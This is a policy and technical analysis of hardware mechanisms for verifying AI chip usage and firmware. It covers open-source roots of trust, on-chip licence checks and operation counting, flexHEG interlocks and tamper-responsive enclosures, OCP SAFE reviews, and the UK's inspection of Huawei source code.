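Google and Nuvoton could not easily have published these parts, because much of the information belongs to other companies. They went ahead without publishing them, and Google evidently trusts the result enough to use it in its own products. But Google chose its manufacturer and can negotiate access to confidential details. A Chinese ministry checking an American accelerator could do neither, and would probably want to see more than the public code.

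## Whether governance logic can be separated from valuable designs

Caliptra's founders could publish a root of trust partly because it contained few of their secrets. A vendor could publish a usage meter or a licence check on similar terms if it could keep that code apart from the designs it wants to protect. Whether it can depends on four premises:

1. The governance logic is small.
2. It needs only a narrow connection to the rest of the chip.
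3. That connection reveals little about the design.
4. Outsiders can trust the open part even if the rest of the chip stays closed.

The premises about size and connection, which concern what the vendor would give away, hold up fairly well for simple mechanisms, but the premise about trust, which concerns what everyone else would get in return, is much weaker.

### How much logic a mechanism needs

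A licence check needs little circuitry or code. Ansari puts the signature-verification circuit in Petrie's embedded off-switch at about 9,000 logic gates, roughly half of one per cent of Caliptra 2.1. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives about two dozen lines of pseudocode for the rule that a device accepts an update only when enough named parties have signed it. A real product would also need a trustworthy clock and protection against reverting to old versions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes Keyfort, a research system that adds both to an existing security framework, along with secure updates and migration between devices, in about 750 lines of code.

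More ambitious claims need far more logic. To show that a cluster used fewer than a certain number of operations to train a model, each device has to record what the others contributed. For a million accelerators, that record would take a manageable 30 megabytes or so. But a regulator that wanted to know what kind of training took place would need a description of every operation, and 100,000 accelerators would generate about a gigabyte of descriptions each second.

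*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests checking those descriptions with a guarantee processor powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing blocks in a Blackwell GPU. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, so if transistor count is proportional to computing power, this processor would need about a billion, some 30 times as many as Caliptra.

A design that large could still be free of trade secrets, because multiplying matrices a second time takes only textbook mathematics, but it would be harder to review. In *flexHEG*, a talk on secure AI hardware, Dalrymple (2025) cites HACMS, a US defence research programme, as evidence that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs. Such work usually relies on mathematical proofs about the code. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove every component of a governance mechanism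 secure under every relevant condition, and suggest concentrating on the most critical components. Their doubt is a good reason to keep those components small.

### What passes between the open and closed parts

A licence check needs to receive a measure of how much work the chip has done and to send a command to slow down. The work could be measured in arithmetic operations, memory transfers, traffic between chips, energy or clock cycles. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for most of these. If their locations were published, rivals would learn little that they couldn't already learn from the performance tools Nvidia gives to programmers.

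The command is more sensitive because it acts through power management, whose methods vendors have good reason to protect. But the open code only has to send the request, and the methods for carrying it out can stay in the closed firmware. A rival reading the open code would learn only that the chip has a speed control, which every modern accelerator has.

Checking claims about the type of work a chip is doing requires broader access, such as to the accelerator's memory or the programs it receives. This exposes the customer more than the vendor, because the memory may contain the customer's model and training data. Nvidia already documents a way for other companies' devices to read GPU memory directly. The usual proposal is to do all the checking on the device and release only a signed result. Customers would then have their own reason to want the checking code published, because it would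 read their most valuable files.

### Knowing which code runs and what it does

A vendor could probably publish a simple licence check without much harm to its business. The main difficulty is that the check would depend on a number from firmware that nobody outside the company can read.

Suppose a chip does 10^15 operations a second, and its licence allows 10^21. At full speed the licence lasts 10^21 ÷ 10^15 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. The code that enforces the licence is public and has a reproducible build. It reads the chip's total operation count from the closed firmware once a second and slows the chip when the count reaches 10^21.

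Suppose the closed firmware reports half the true number of operations. The total then grows by only 5 × 10^14 a second, so the licence lasts about 23 days and the chip does 2 × 10^21 operations. With one licence each, 10,000 such chips would do 2 × 10^25 operations between them, twice the 10^25 at which they should stop. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations.

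Attestation would not reveal whether the closed firmware was miscounting. The root of trust would measure the open and closed code correctly, and both hashes would match the vendor's published list. Outsiders could rebuild the licence check and confirm that it had no bugs. But a hash only identifies which closed firmware is running, and does not show that its counts are accurate. The closed firmware could also acknowledge the command to slow down and do nothing, and attestation would not reveal that either.

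Attestation makes some kinds of cheating harder. If a vendor gave one favoured customer a version of the firmware that undercounted, its hash would differ from everyone else's. The vendor would instead have to hide the false count in the version that all its customers ran, perhaps so that it affected only certain serial numbers, and more people would have a chance to find it.

Some newer systems also check code while it runs. Gomes describes TALOS, a research prototype that checks whether a program departs from its expected path through its instructions. This could expose an attacker who took over the closed firmware after start-up, but not a vendor that had written the firmware to undercount, because the undercounting would be part of the expected path.

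A US regulator might reasonably accept closed counting firmware, since it can demand Nvidia's source code and punish the company for a false count. A Chinese ministry can do neither, so even if the licence check were open, the ministry would have little more than Nvidia's word that the closed counter feeding it was accurate.

### Checking the count

A regulator could avoid relying on the firmware's count. The open module could have its own clock and treat the chip as running at full speed whenever it is on. The licence would then run out after the chip had been on for 11.6 days. The vendor would have to disclose only the chip's top speed, which customers can test. But owners would use up their licences while their chips sat idle, and a regulator couldn't distinguish a training run from a chip waiting for work.

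If the regulator needs the real number, it has several ways to check it:

| Method | What the vendor reveals | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter with published RTL | The counter and the signals that feed it | A new chip design | The factory may not have followed the RTL |
| Outside power measurement | Almost nothing | A sensor for each accelerator or server | Power gives only a rough count |
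| Outside network measurement | Almost nothing about the chip, but possibly something about the customer's work | A device on each link | Work inside a single chip stays hidden |
| Confidential review of the reporting code | The code, but only to the reviewers | Expert time for each new release | Everyone else has to trust the reviewers |

The published counter would have to take its signal straight from the arithmetic units, because any closed logic in between could halve it. The RTL would therefore show how those units signal that an operation is finished, which is a small piece of a valuable design. Time is a bigger obstacle than secrecy. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread.

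In the example, a power meter would show the chip running at full load for 23 days while the firmware reported half as much work, but that mismatch would not prove the report false. A typical data-centre GPU can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, for roughly similar power, so a count that seemed too low by half might only mean that the customer had used 16-bit numbers. Ansari also knows of no published study that measures how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training.

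Several measurements together would be harder to falsify than one. A vendor that halved its reported operation count would also have to falsify the figures for memory transfers and network traffic to match, and it could not falsify a reading from someone else's power meter. Comparing the measurements should catch large discrepancies, but it could easily miss a count that was 5% too low.

Confidential review needs no new hardware, and a competent reviewer would probably spot code that halved a number. But reviewers would have to check more than the reporting code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* quotes a description of Nvidia's GSP as having full access to everything in the GPU. If so, any other code running on the GSP with the same privileges might be able to change the number after the reporting code produced it.

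### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most complete proposal for avoiding trust in the closed firmware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Dalrymple proposed the concept, and Petrie and colleagues expanded it in a set of reports for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. They want rival states to be able to verify each other's claims about AI without showing their models to an inspector. The design includes a guarantee processor and a tamper-proof enclosure. Its stronger versions add an "interlock", which all data must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator.

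The guarantee processor is a general-purpose computer with its own keys, clock and random number source. It checks the rules and signs statements about what the accelerator has done. Petrie and colleagues want its design and code to be open source, but a dishonest manufacturer could still build something different. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore suggests scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the design. Another option is to buy three processors from different manufacturers and act only when at least two agree.

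#### Counting operations across a cluster

With an interlock on every accelerator, a limit on the total operations used for training could work like this:

1. Every accelerator is switched off and on again to clear its memory, and its interlock starts a new count at zero.
2. The guarantee processors exchange keys, so that each accelerator can communicate only with approved partners.
3. Each interlock records how many operations its own accelerator has done. When the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its whole record.
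4. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its record. For those already listed, it keeps the higher number.
5. When the trained model leaves the cluster, the guarantee processor signs a certificate of the total. It could certify only that the total was below the limit.

The interlocks keep a separate tally for each accelerator to avoid counting work twice. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, B's total would be 3,000, including A's 2,000. A would then add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two had done only 3,000.

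A developer could also try to split one long training run into several short ones by saving a half-trained model and reloading it as if it were ordinary data. The interlock could require an auditor to vouch for large amounts of incoming data, or delay it. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take a developer about 30 months.

#### How far this solves the problem

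The interlock can stop the flow of data itself, so it doesn't depend on closed firmware to carry out a command to slow the chip down. It also detects which accelerators exchange data, so it doesn't need to rely on their reports about that. The vendor can disclose less because the interlock works without details of the accelerator's internal design.

The scheme does not fully solve the problem of counting. It assumes that each interlock already has an accurate count of its own accelerator's operations, and the suggested sources for that count are the accelerator's performance counters, the programs sent to it and its power use. If an interlock relied on a counter and closed firmware halved the reading, the interlock would pass the false number to the whole cluster.

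A more demanding version could catch this. The developer would declare each operation, and the guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of these operations and compare the results with those in the accelerator's memory. If the accelerator secretly did twice as much training as declared, the model would no longer match what the declared operations should have produced. This is probably the best answer to undercounting, but also the least developed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that the system for describing and checking operations, including the tools to translate existing programs, would take about 24 person-years of work. The guarantee processor would also need a reliable way to read the accelerator's memory.

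If an H100 did the encryption itself, it would use about 3% of its computing power to encrypt everything it sent over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, and about 11% to encrypt all traffic to and from its memory. Dedicated circuits might be more efficient. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much performance an accelerator would lose if all its data passed through a guarantee processor.

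#### The enclosure

The enclosure protects the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor from the owner. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough if a country only wants to learn of cheating afterwards. A tamper-responsive one also reacts, and might wipe the device's keys when a drill or probe breaks a fine conductive mesh in its walls. It could also destroy the accelerator by discharging capacitors into it or by setting off a tiny amount of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot.

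Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This partly addresses Nvidia's worry about hackers and kill switches, although a false alarm could still ruin an expensive GPU.

Companies already sell tamper-responsive enclosures for small devices that guard cryptographic keys. In April 2025, only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest US government security rating. Adapting these enclosures to accelerators is hard because a Blackwell GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure to remove it. Technicians also need to replace failed parts. A larger enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, would be easier to design, but an attacker who broke into it would get many GPUs at once.

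Existing tamper-detecting enclosures also conflict with the demand for openness. Their makers publish little about how they detect tampering, because physical defences often depend on the attacker not knowing where the sensors are. A state that saw the full design would also learn where to drill without triggering the sensors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that national governments could probably break the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

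#### Who sets the rules

Either the owner alone or a group of governments could choose the rules that a flexHEG device enforces. A device that only signs statements the owner has asked for is not a kill switch. But Petrie and colleagues also suggest that a flexHEG device could stop the accelerator unless the owner installs an update about every three months. Whoever signed the updates could then disable the accelerator by withholding them.

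One safeguard would be a permanent fallback that let the chip run at reduced speed, so buyers could be sure that no government would cut them off completely. But nobody could withdraw the fallback if it had a security hole, so smugglers might be able to exploit the hole for as long as the chips lasted.

### Which versions need the chipmaker

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares four ways to add such functions to accelerators, with very different demands on the vendor.

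| Version | Help needed from the chipmaker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software in a protected environment on the server's processor | None beyond existing security features | The owner can simply run other software |
| New firmware for existing chips | A great deal, because the vendor must sign it | Outsiders still can't inspect the chip around it |
| Separate device added to the server | Little in principle | The owner may be able to disconnect or deceive it |
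| Circuits built into the accelerator | A great deal, including design changes | It would take years to replace older chips |

Built-in circuits would offer the best security. By the report's rough estimate, they would displace older accelerators in the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer began work.

A separate device is the main hope for a government or research group that can't get Nvidia's cooperation. The most promising place for one is the network card, which connects a server's accelerators to those in other servers. Buyers can sometimes choose another company's card. Amazon, for example, has been fitting its own to Nvidia's 72-GPU NVL72 racks.

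But those 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card. An interlock on the card could therefore monitor what enters and leaves the rack, but not what the GPUs inside were doing. The card could try to read the GPUs' memory, but according to the report, a skilled attacker might feed it false data, and Nvidia's confidential-computing mode blocked such access by other companies' devices. An outsider can build this version without Nvidia, but would probably need its help to make it trustworthy.

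### What people have built so far

Nobody appears to have shown a complete flexHEG device in public. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentioned one prototype in April 2025, which measured an accelerator's power use in detail. The prototype was therefore a version of the outside power meter, with the same difficulty in converting watts into operations. A year later, Ansari still cited a lack of working prototypes for on-chip metering.

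Researchers and companies have built some related parts. Wang (2025) presented ccAI, a prototype for confidential AI computing that processes the packets sent over PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processor and its accelerators. An interlock on that connection would also have to process packets without slowing the accelerator much. Unlike ccAI, which protects the user's data, an interlock has to resist the user's own attempts to defeat it.

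In November 2026, AMD introduced a version of its commercial Versal chips, which customers can reconfigure for different tasks, with a tamper-responsive shield. The shield is a second layer of silicon, full of sensors, bonded to the back of the chip. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the chip will not start if someone removes or tampers with this layer. The intended customers include defence and financial technology companies. This shows that a large chipmaker will build strong physical defences when customers want them for their own protection. A large GPU would be harder to shield because the layer could get between the chip and its cooler.

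Funding has been small by chip industry standards. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants worth about $4.1 million, the largest being $1.2 million for the engineering company Amodo Design. Another $461,000 was for TamperSec, a start-up working on enclosures. jonathan h's job advertisement for TamperSec describes its product as preventing nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, but gives no test results.

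The 2025 roadmap for a project independent of the chipmakers put the cost at $10 million to $100 million. Its estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them into a working system. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, published by the Washington think tank IFP and written by one of the people behind the flexHEG reports, proposes a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to develop the technology into a mature prototype. IFP argues that companies are unlikely to build it themselves because none has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives.

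Gomes thinks the main obstacle to hardware governance is getting chipmakers to adopt it, rather than technical feasibility. That seems right for a location check or a basic licence, which Nvidia could add with existing methods. It is too optimistic for flexHEG, because nobody has yet demonstrated the part that would verify an accelerator's work without trusting the accelerator. Petrie and his co-authors hoped flexHEG would be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

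### Where the governance code could run

A vendor that agreed to publish governance code could run it inside Caliptra's core, on the adjacent Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), or on a separate guarantee processor.

The core's code is already public and reviewed, but Caliptra's founders want to keep it small and identical on every chip. A licence check would add complexity to the part that guards the chip's keys, so a bug in either might endanger the other. The core also can't independently measure how much work the accelerator does. It would have to get that number from the rest of the chip, so the undercounting problem would remain.

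The MCU is a more natural place for governance code because it already runs each vendor's own start-up code, and a vendor could connect it to the usage counters and speed controls. But the vendor's closed code might run beside the governance code. If the vendor packed both into one file, the chip would report a single hash for the whole file, which outsiders could not reproduce from the published code alone. To avoid this, the vendor would need to load the governance code as a separate file with its own measurement. It would also need to publish the operating system that keeps the two apart, since closed code with full control of the MCU could alter the open code after start-up.

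A separate guarantee processor, perhaps based on OpenTitan or Caliptra, runs governance code on a different computer from closed code, and a company other than the accelerator's vendor could make it. It is the only one of the three options that doesn't need the vendor to host the code, though it may still depend on the vendor's counters. But it costs more, is easier to disconnect, and concentrates control in one component that could fail or be attacked.

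The choice also depends on how determined the chip's owner is to cheat. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package, but a governance mechanism's threat model can't, because the chip's users may be the attackers, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could use it to sign false reports that the chip was obeying the rules.

Each chip has a different secret, so the owner would have to repeat the attack on every one. If the attack cost $100,000 a chip, a smuggler would do better to buy GPUs without the mechanism, but $1,000 would be a minor expense on a GPU that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

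O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between owners who will spend little on cheating, those who will spend heavily but don't want to be caught, and those who don't care who finds out. Code on the MCU could be good enough for a domestic regulator dealing with established cloud companies, most of which would risk far more than they could gain by opening chips. Against an owner who will spend heavily in secret, the mechanism would also need tamper-evident seals and inspections. A government willing to cheat openly could ignore both, so restraining it would take a tamper-responsive enclosure around the whole accelerator, wherever the code ran.

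## Outside review of firmware that stays confidential

Even a published licence check would depend on counters and power controls that vendors are unlikely to publish. But a vendor can let selected outsiders read closed code under a confidentiality agreement, or publish only the code that customers most need to trust. The Open Compute Project runs a programme of confidential reviews called SAFE, and the UK government spent a decade inspecting source code from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. AMD has published its SEV firmware and Intel has published its TDX module, both of which protect virtual machines on the companies' server processors.

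| Arrangement | Who sees the code | What everyone else gets | What ties the code to the shipped binary | Whom outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE review | A reviewer the vendor hires | A short signed report | A hash in the report | The reviewer, and the vendor to supply the right source |
| AMD's SEV firmware | Anyone | Source code, apparently incomplete | A version number | AMD |
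| Intel's TDX module | Anyone | Source code, build instructions and signed binaries | Anyone can rebuild the binary | Intel, for the processor underneath |
| UK inspection of Huawei | About 40 vetted staff | A yearly summary of findings | Inspectors matched some products themselves | The inspectors and the UK government |

### How a SAFE review works

Before SAFE, individual buyers often commissioned their own audits of suppliers' firmware. Other customers seldom saw the results, and many auditors looked at a device only once, so flaws in later updates went unnoticed. In October 2023 the Open Compute Project, with Microsoft and Google, launched SAFE so that one review could serve every customer. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) lists among its aims reducing the "competitive objections" that stop vendors from sharing source code. A review has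 five steps:

1. The vendor chooses a reviewer from an approved list, and they agree on what to examine. A customer can also ask for a review.
2. The reviewer reads the source code of the device's read-only memory and updatable firmware, looking for vulnerabilities.
3. The vendor fixes what it can, and the reviewer checks the fixes.
4. The reviewer gives the vendor a detailed report, usually under a confidentiality agreement.
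5. If the vendor asks for one, the reviewer signs a short report for publication on GitHub.

Reviews have three levels. Scope 1 covers the source code, Scope 2 adds the boundaries between a device's components, and Scope 3 adds physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip's voltage. Smugglers could use the same physical attacks on a governance mechanism. In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe a Scope 3 review in which their team at NCC Group tried to make a device skip its firmware checks. The team quickly showed that such an attack was plausible.

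Scope 1 also comes close to a search for kill switches. The reviewer should describe any sensitive functions in the firmware, including remote updates and remote "command and control", even if they have no bugs. But the framework doesn't require this description in the public report, so customers may never see it.

#### Who approves the reviewers

A technical committee at the Open Compute Project approves reviewers, based mainly on samples of their past reports. It looks for evidence that they can find vulnerabilities and can also justify a conclusion that none exists, which takes much more work. New reviewers serve a year's probation and then need reapproval every one to three years. The committee can remove a reviewer who loses control of a signing key or endorses firmware with a password written into the code. A company can't review a vendor that controls it, and nobody affiliated with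 a firm that sells exploits can be a reviewer.

These rules create a conflict of interest because the vendor chooses and hires the reviewer. A reviewer known for harsh reports might lose business to a gentler one. The first three reviewers were Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group. IOActive's *Open Compute Project Security Appraisal Framework Evaluation* describes the company as a core contributor to the review methods, so some of the people who apply the rules also helped write them, though this is understandable in a small field.

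#### What the short report contains

The short report names the vendor, the device and the firmware version, summarises what the reviewer examined, and lists vulnerabilities with a severity score for each. It also contains a hash of the firmware. For the toy chip's firmware, "hello", the hash would begin 2cf24dba. A customer could check the reviewer's signature and then look for the same hash in the chip's attestation report. If the maker later shipped "Hello", the hashes would no longer match, and the new version would need its own review. Kondziela and colleagues explain that follow-up reviews concentrate on the changes.

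The hash identifies a binary, but the reviewer mostly reads source code. The framework doesn't explicitly require reviewers to build the binary themselves. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) lists the origin of the firmware code among the things reviewers assess, so some may well check that the source matches the binary. A reviewer who didn't would be relying on the vendor to have supplied the right source.

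The vendor also controls what the public learns. It can keep a serious flaw out of the report, or delay the whole report, typically for up to 90 days while it works on a fix. It can also never publish. If a device has no short report, outsiders can't tell whether nobody has reviewed it, the vendor is still fixing a flaw, or the vendor disliked the result. But the reviewer can refuse to issue a short report if the vendor withheld information needed for a full review.

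A SAFE review has no pass or fail result, but the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* page offers reviewed devices an "approved" designation and a logo, which a hurried buyer could mistake for a pass. In January 2026 the organisation added a set of requirements called SOLID, against which reviewers can judge a device. *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes one company's review service, lists some of them. Under these requirements, accelerators need a root of trust that measures their firmware, and Caliptra is preferred for platforms that need a dedicated one. None of the listed requirements obliges a vendor to publish firmware.

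### Which accelerator vendors have taken part

AMD has taken part since the launch. Bryankel wrote in October 2023 that AMD was among the first companies to prototype a short report, for its MI300X data-centre GPUs. AMD was evidently willing to consider outside review of a product that competes directly with Nvidia's, though a prototype is weaker evidence than a series of reports on shipped firmware. AMD said it expected the programme to make audits quicker to schedule and to improve its security.

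The other early participants were Intel, which demonstrated a system that combined short reports with attestation, and the memory maker SK hynix, which published a report on a solid-state drive. Reviewers have also examined Caliptra under SAFE, according to Bryankel. The launch announcement did not list Nvidia as a participant, and it is unclear whether the company has joined since.

Nvidia submits some of its hardware to outside testing. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a notice from a consultancy that worked with Nvidia, reports that the H100 met Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. To certify a module, an accredited laboratory tests it against a fixed list of requirements. The certificate is a reason to trust the GPU's encryption, but the laboratory is not tasked with searching all of the GPU's firmware for undisclosed commands.

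### Security firmware that AMD and Intel published

On August 30, 2023, AMD released the source code for version 1.55.25 of its SEV firmware, which is for its fourth-generation EPYC server processors. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell virtual machines that rely on SEV, so a flaw in it could affect many companies. But the release covers only one of the programs on AMD's security processor, as a commenter in the Phoronix forum pointed out, and it includes no GPU firmware.

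The AMD licence allows people to copy and modify the code, but only to evaluate it for use with AMD's hardware. It also forbids them to use the code to develop inventions for patenting, analyse their own patents or amend their patent applications. These patent restrictions suggest that AMD worries about patent holders searching its source code for infringements. Most other evidence of this fear is hearsay. AMD still published the code, using the licence to reduce the risk. Other vendors could do the same with governance code, although a licence can't stop someone from breaking its terms in private.

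Outsiders probably can't rebuild the firmware that AMD ships. The commenter complained that files were missing, and in May 2024 AMD had published no packaged releases alongside the source code. Readers therefore have to trust AMD that the code matches the version in their servers. They also can't run their own version, because it would need AMD's signature. AMD says new SEV firmware reaches these servers through system BIOS updates.

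Intel has gone further with its TDX module, which keeps virtual machines separate from the other software on a server. Since August 2022, it has published the module's source code in its *tdx-module* repository, with instructions for a reproducible build, so that people can review the code and reproduce the official binary. The processor includes a hash of the module in its attestation reports. A customer can therefore read the source, build the binary and check that a rented server is running it. The customer still can't replace the module, because the processor runs only versions that Intel has signed.

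Even when code is published, reviewers can still need the vendor's help to understand it. Google (2023) spent nine months reviewing Intel's TDX and met regularly with Intel's engineers, who explained what the documents and code left unclear. The reviewers considered 81 possible ways to attack TDX and confirmed 10 security problems. Google then published a full report, so other customers benefited from explanations that Intel had given only to Google's engineers.

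The TDX module also depends on microcode and circuits that Intel keeps closed, so customers have to trust those parts. But Intel has shown that a large chipmaker can publish security code for a mainstream product, let anyone check the binary and still stop owners from changing it. A licence check on an accelerator would need the same combination.

### The UK's inspection of Huawei

Huawei's broadband and mobile equipment carries a lot of the UK's communications, and the government worried that China might use it for spying or sabotage. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where inspectors could examine its products and source code. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* explains how the centre worked.

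Huawei owned the centre, but its 39 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the list of products to inspect. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. Inspectors sent their findings to Huawei, the NCSC and the phone companies concerned, while the public got a summary. In 2019 the inspectors delayed giving Huawei the details of one flaw so that the UK could protect itself before anyone in China knew about it.

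#### Matching the source to the binary

Inspectors who read source code also have to know that it matches the software running on the equipment in use. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* noted that Huawei could otherwise have given inspectors a clean version and shipped another with a backdoor.

The inspectors first tried to match Huawei's source code to its builds in 2011 and couldn't. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), staff in China had been sending only the source code for features that UK phone companies had bought. Huawei promised the full code in 2016 and appears to have supplied it from 2017. By the end of 2018 the inspectors had matched one product. They matched eight builds in 2019, and Huawei supplied eight that met the requirement in 2020. Each match in 2019 was a special project rather than a normal result of how Huawei built its software.

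An accelerator vendor could probably do this faster. The inspectors had to examine five versions of one 5G base station because the UK's four mobile operators all used different software, whereas Nvidia supplies the same few GSP firmware files to everyone. But Nvidia changes those files with its driver releases, so inspectors would have to keep repeating the work.

#### What the inspectors found

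The inspectors found a lot of bad code, including default passwords, weak encryption and programming errors that could let an attacker crash or take over equipment. In 2019 they discovered critical flaws in broadband equipment, and UK operators had to take "extraordinary action" to limit the danger. Huawei fixed the flaws, but the fix added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences.

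The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. This judgement covered only the flaws it knew of, so it could not rule out a backdoor. A careful saboteur would try to make a backdoor look like an ordinary mistake, and one of the many mistakes the inspectors found might have been deliberate.

They also couldn't confirm Huawei's statement that the base stations used software from a worldwide product line, so they couldn't rely on inspections in other countries. They had no evidence that Huawei's next products would be better. The oversight board gave only "limited" assurance about the equipment, and said it could give even that only because the inspectors already understood the equipment's defects fairly well.

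The arrangement then ran into trouble, mainly because of US sanctions rather than the code. In May 2020 the United States tightened the sanctions, and Huawei had to replace American-designed parts. The NCSC feared it could no longer give enough assurance about some of the changed products. Although the inspectors had never reported finding a deliberate backdoor, the UK government advised operators that July to stop buying certain Huawei equipment and announced that Huawei would be removed from 5G networks by 2027.

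### Whom these arrangements could satisfy

#### Customers

Most large customers would probably accept a SAFE review of an accelerator's firmware. Microsoft and Google helped to create the programme, and a buyer of their size can also ask a vendor for the confidential report. A small company would see only the short report. It could still learn from that whether an independent expert had examined the firmware on its GPUs, which it can't learn from Nvidia's own attestation now.

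A customer who fears a hidden kill switch also needs the reviewer's description of remote functions. Nvidia could ask a reviewer to examine its firmware for commands that disable or locate a GPU, and publish the findings with the firmware's hash, without having to publish any source code. Reber, Nvidia's security chief, has called for independent validation, and such a review would give outsiders some evidence for his denial of kill switches and backdoors.

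#### Regulators

A regulator has to worry about the vendor and the chip's owner as well as outside attackers, but SAFE reviewers look mainly for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Firmware that reported half the true number of operations might have no such weakness, so a reviewer could miss the false count unless asked to check the counter.

A US regulator could adapt the programme by choosing the reviewers itself, telling them to test the counter and reading their full reports. It could then accept attestation reports only from chips whose firmware hash a reviewer had approved. Huawei's record is a good reason to require from the start that reviewers build the binary themselves.

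The cost would be manageable for a few vendors, since the UK inspected many of Huawei's products with about 40 people, but reviewing firmware quickly would be harder. If reviewers needed months to approve each release, operators would have to choose between old firmware with known security holes and new firmware that the regulator hadn't yet accepted. The regulator could let urgent fixes through and review them afterwards, but a dishonest vendor could abuse that exception.

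#### Rival states

A Chinese ministry would have little reason to trust a review by an American or British company that Nvidia had hired. It would want its own inspectors to read the code, as the UK did with Huawei's. Nvidia would be taking a larger risk than Huawei took, because the inspectors might pass on what they learned to Huawei, which now makes accelerators. The UK had no equipment maker of comparable size to benefit from Huawei's secrets.

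Nvidia might also need a US export licence to show Chinese officials its firmware. US export rules generally don't cover source code that anyone may download, so publishing a small module could be legally simpler than showing it to selected foreign inspectors.

Even if both governments allowed inspections, the UK's experience suggests that inspectors would find many bugs and still be unable to rule out a backdoor. The UK could accept limited assurance because it controlled the networks and could order operators to fix or remove equipment. A state relying on a treaty to limit another country's AI training couldn't order that country to fix or remove its chips.

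For any code small enough to publish, Intel's approach would suit a rival state better. Chinese engineers could rebuild a licence check as often as they liked without asking the vendor or revealing what they were looking for. They would still need an independent way to check the closed counters and circuits underneath, and they would have no reason to trust a SAFE report or a visit to the vendor's inspection centre for that.
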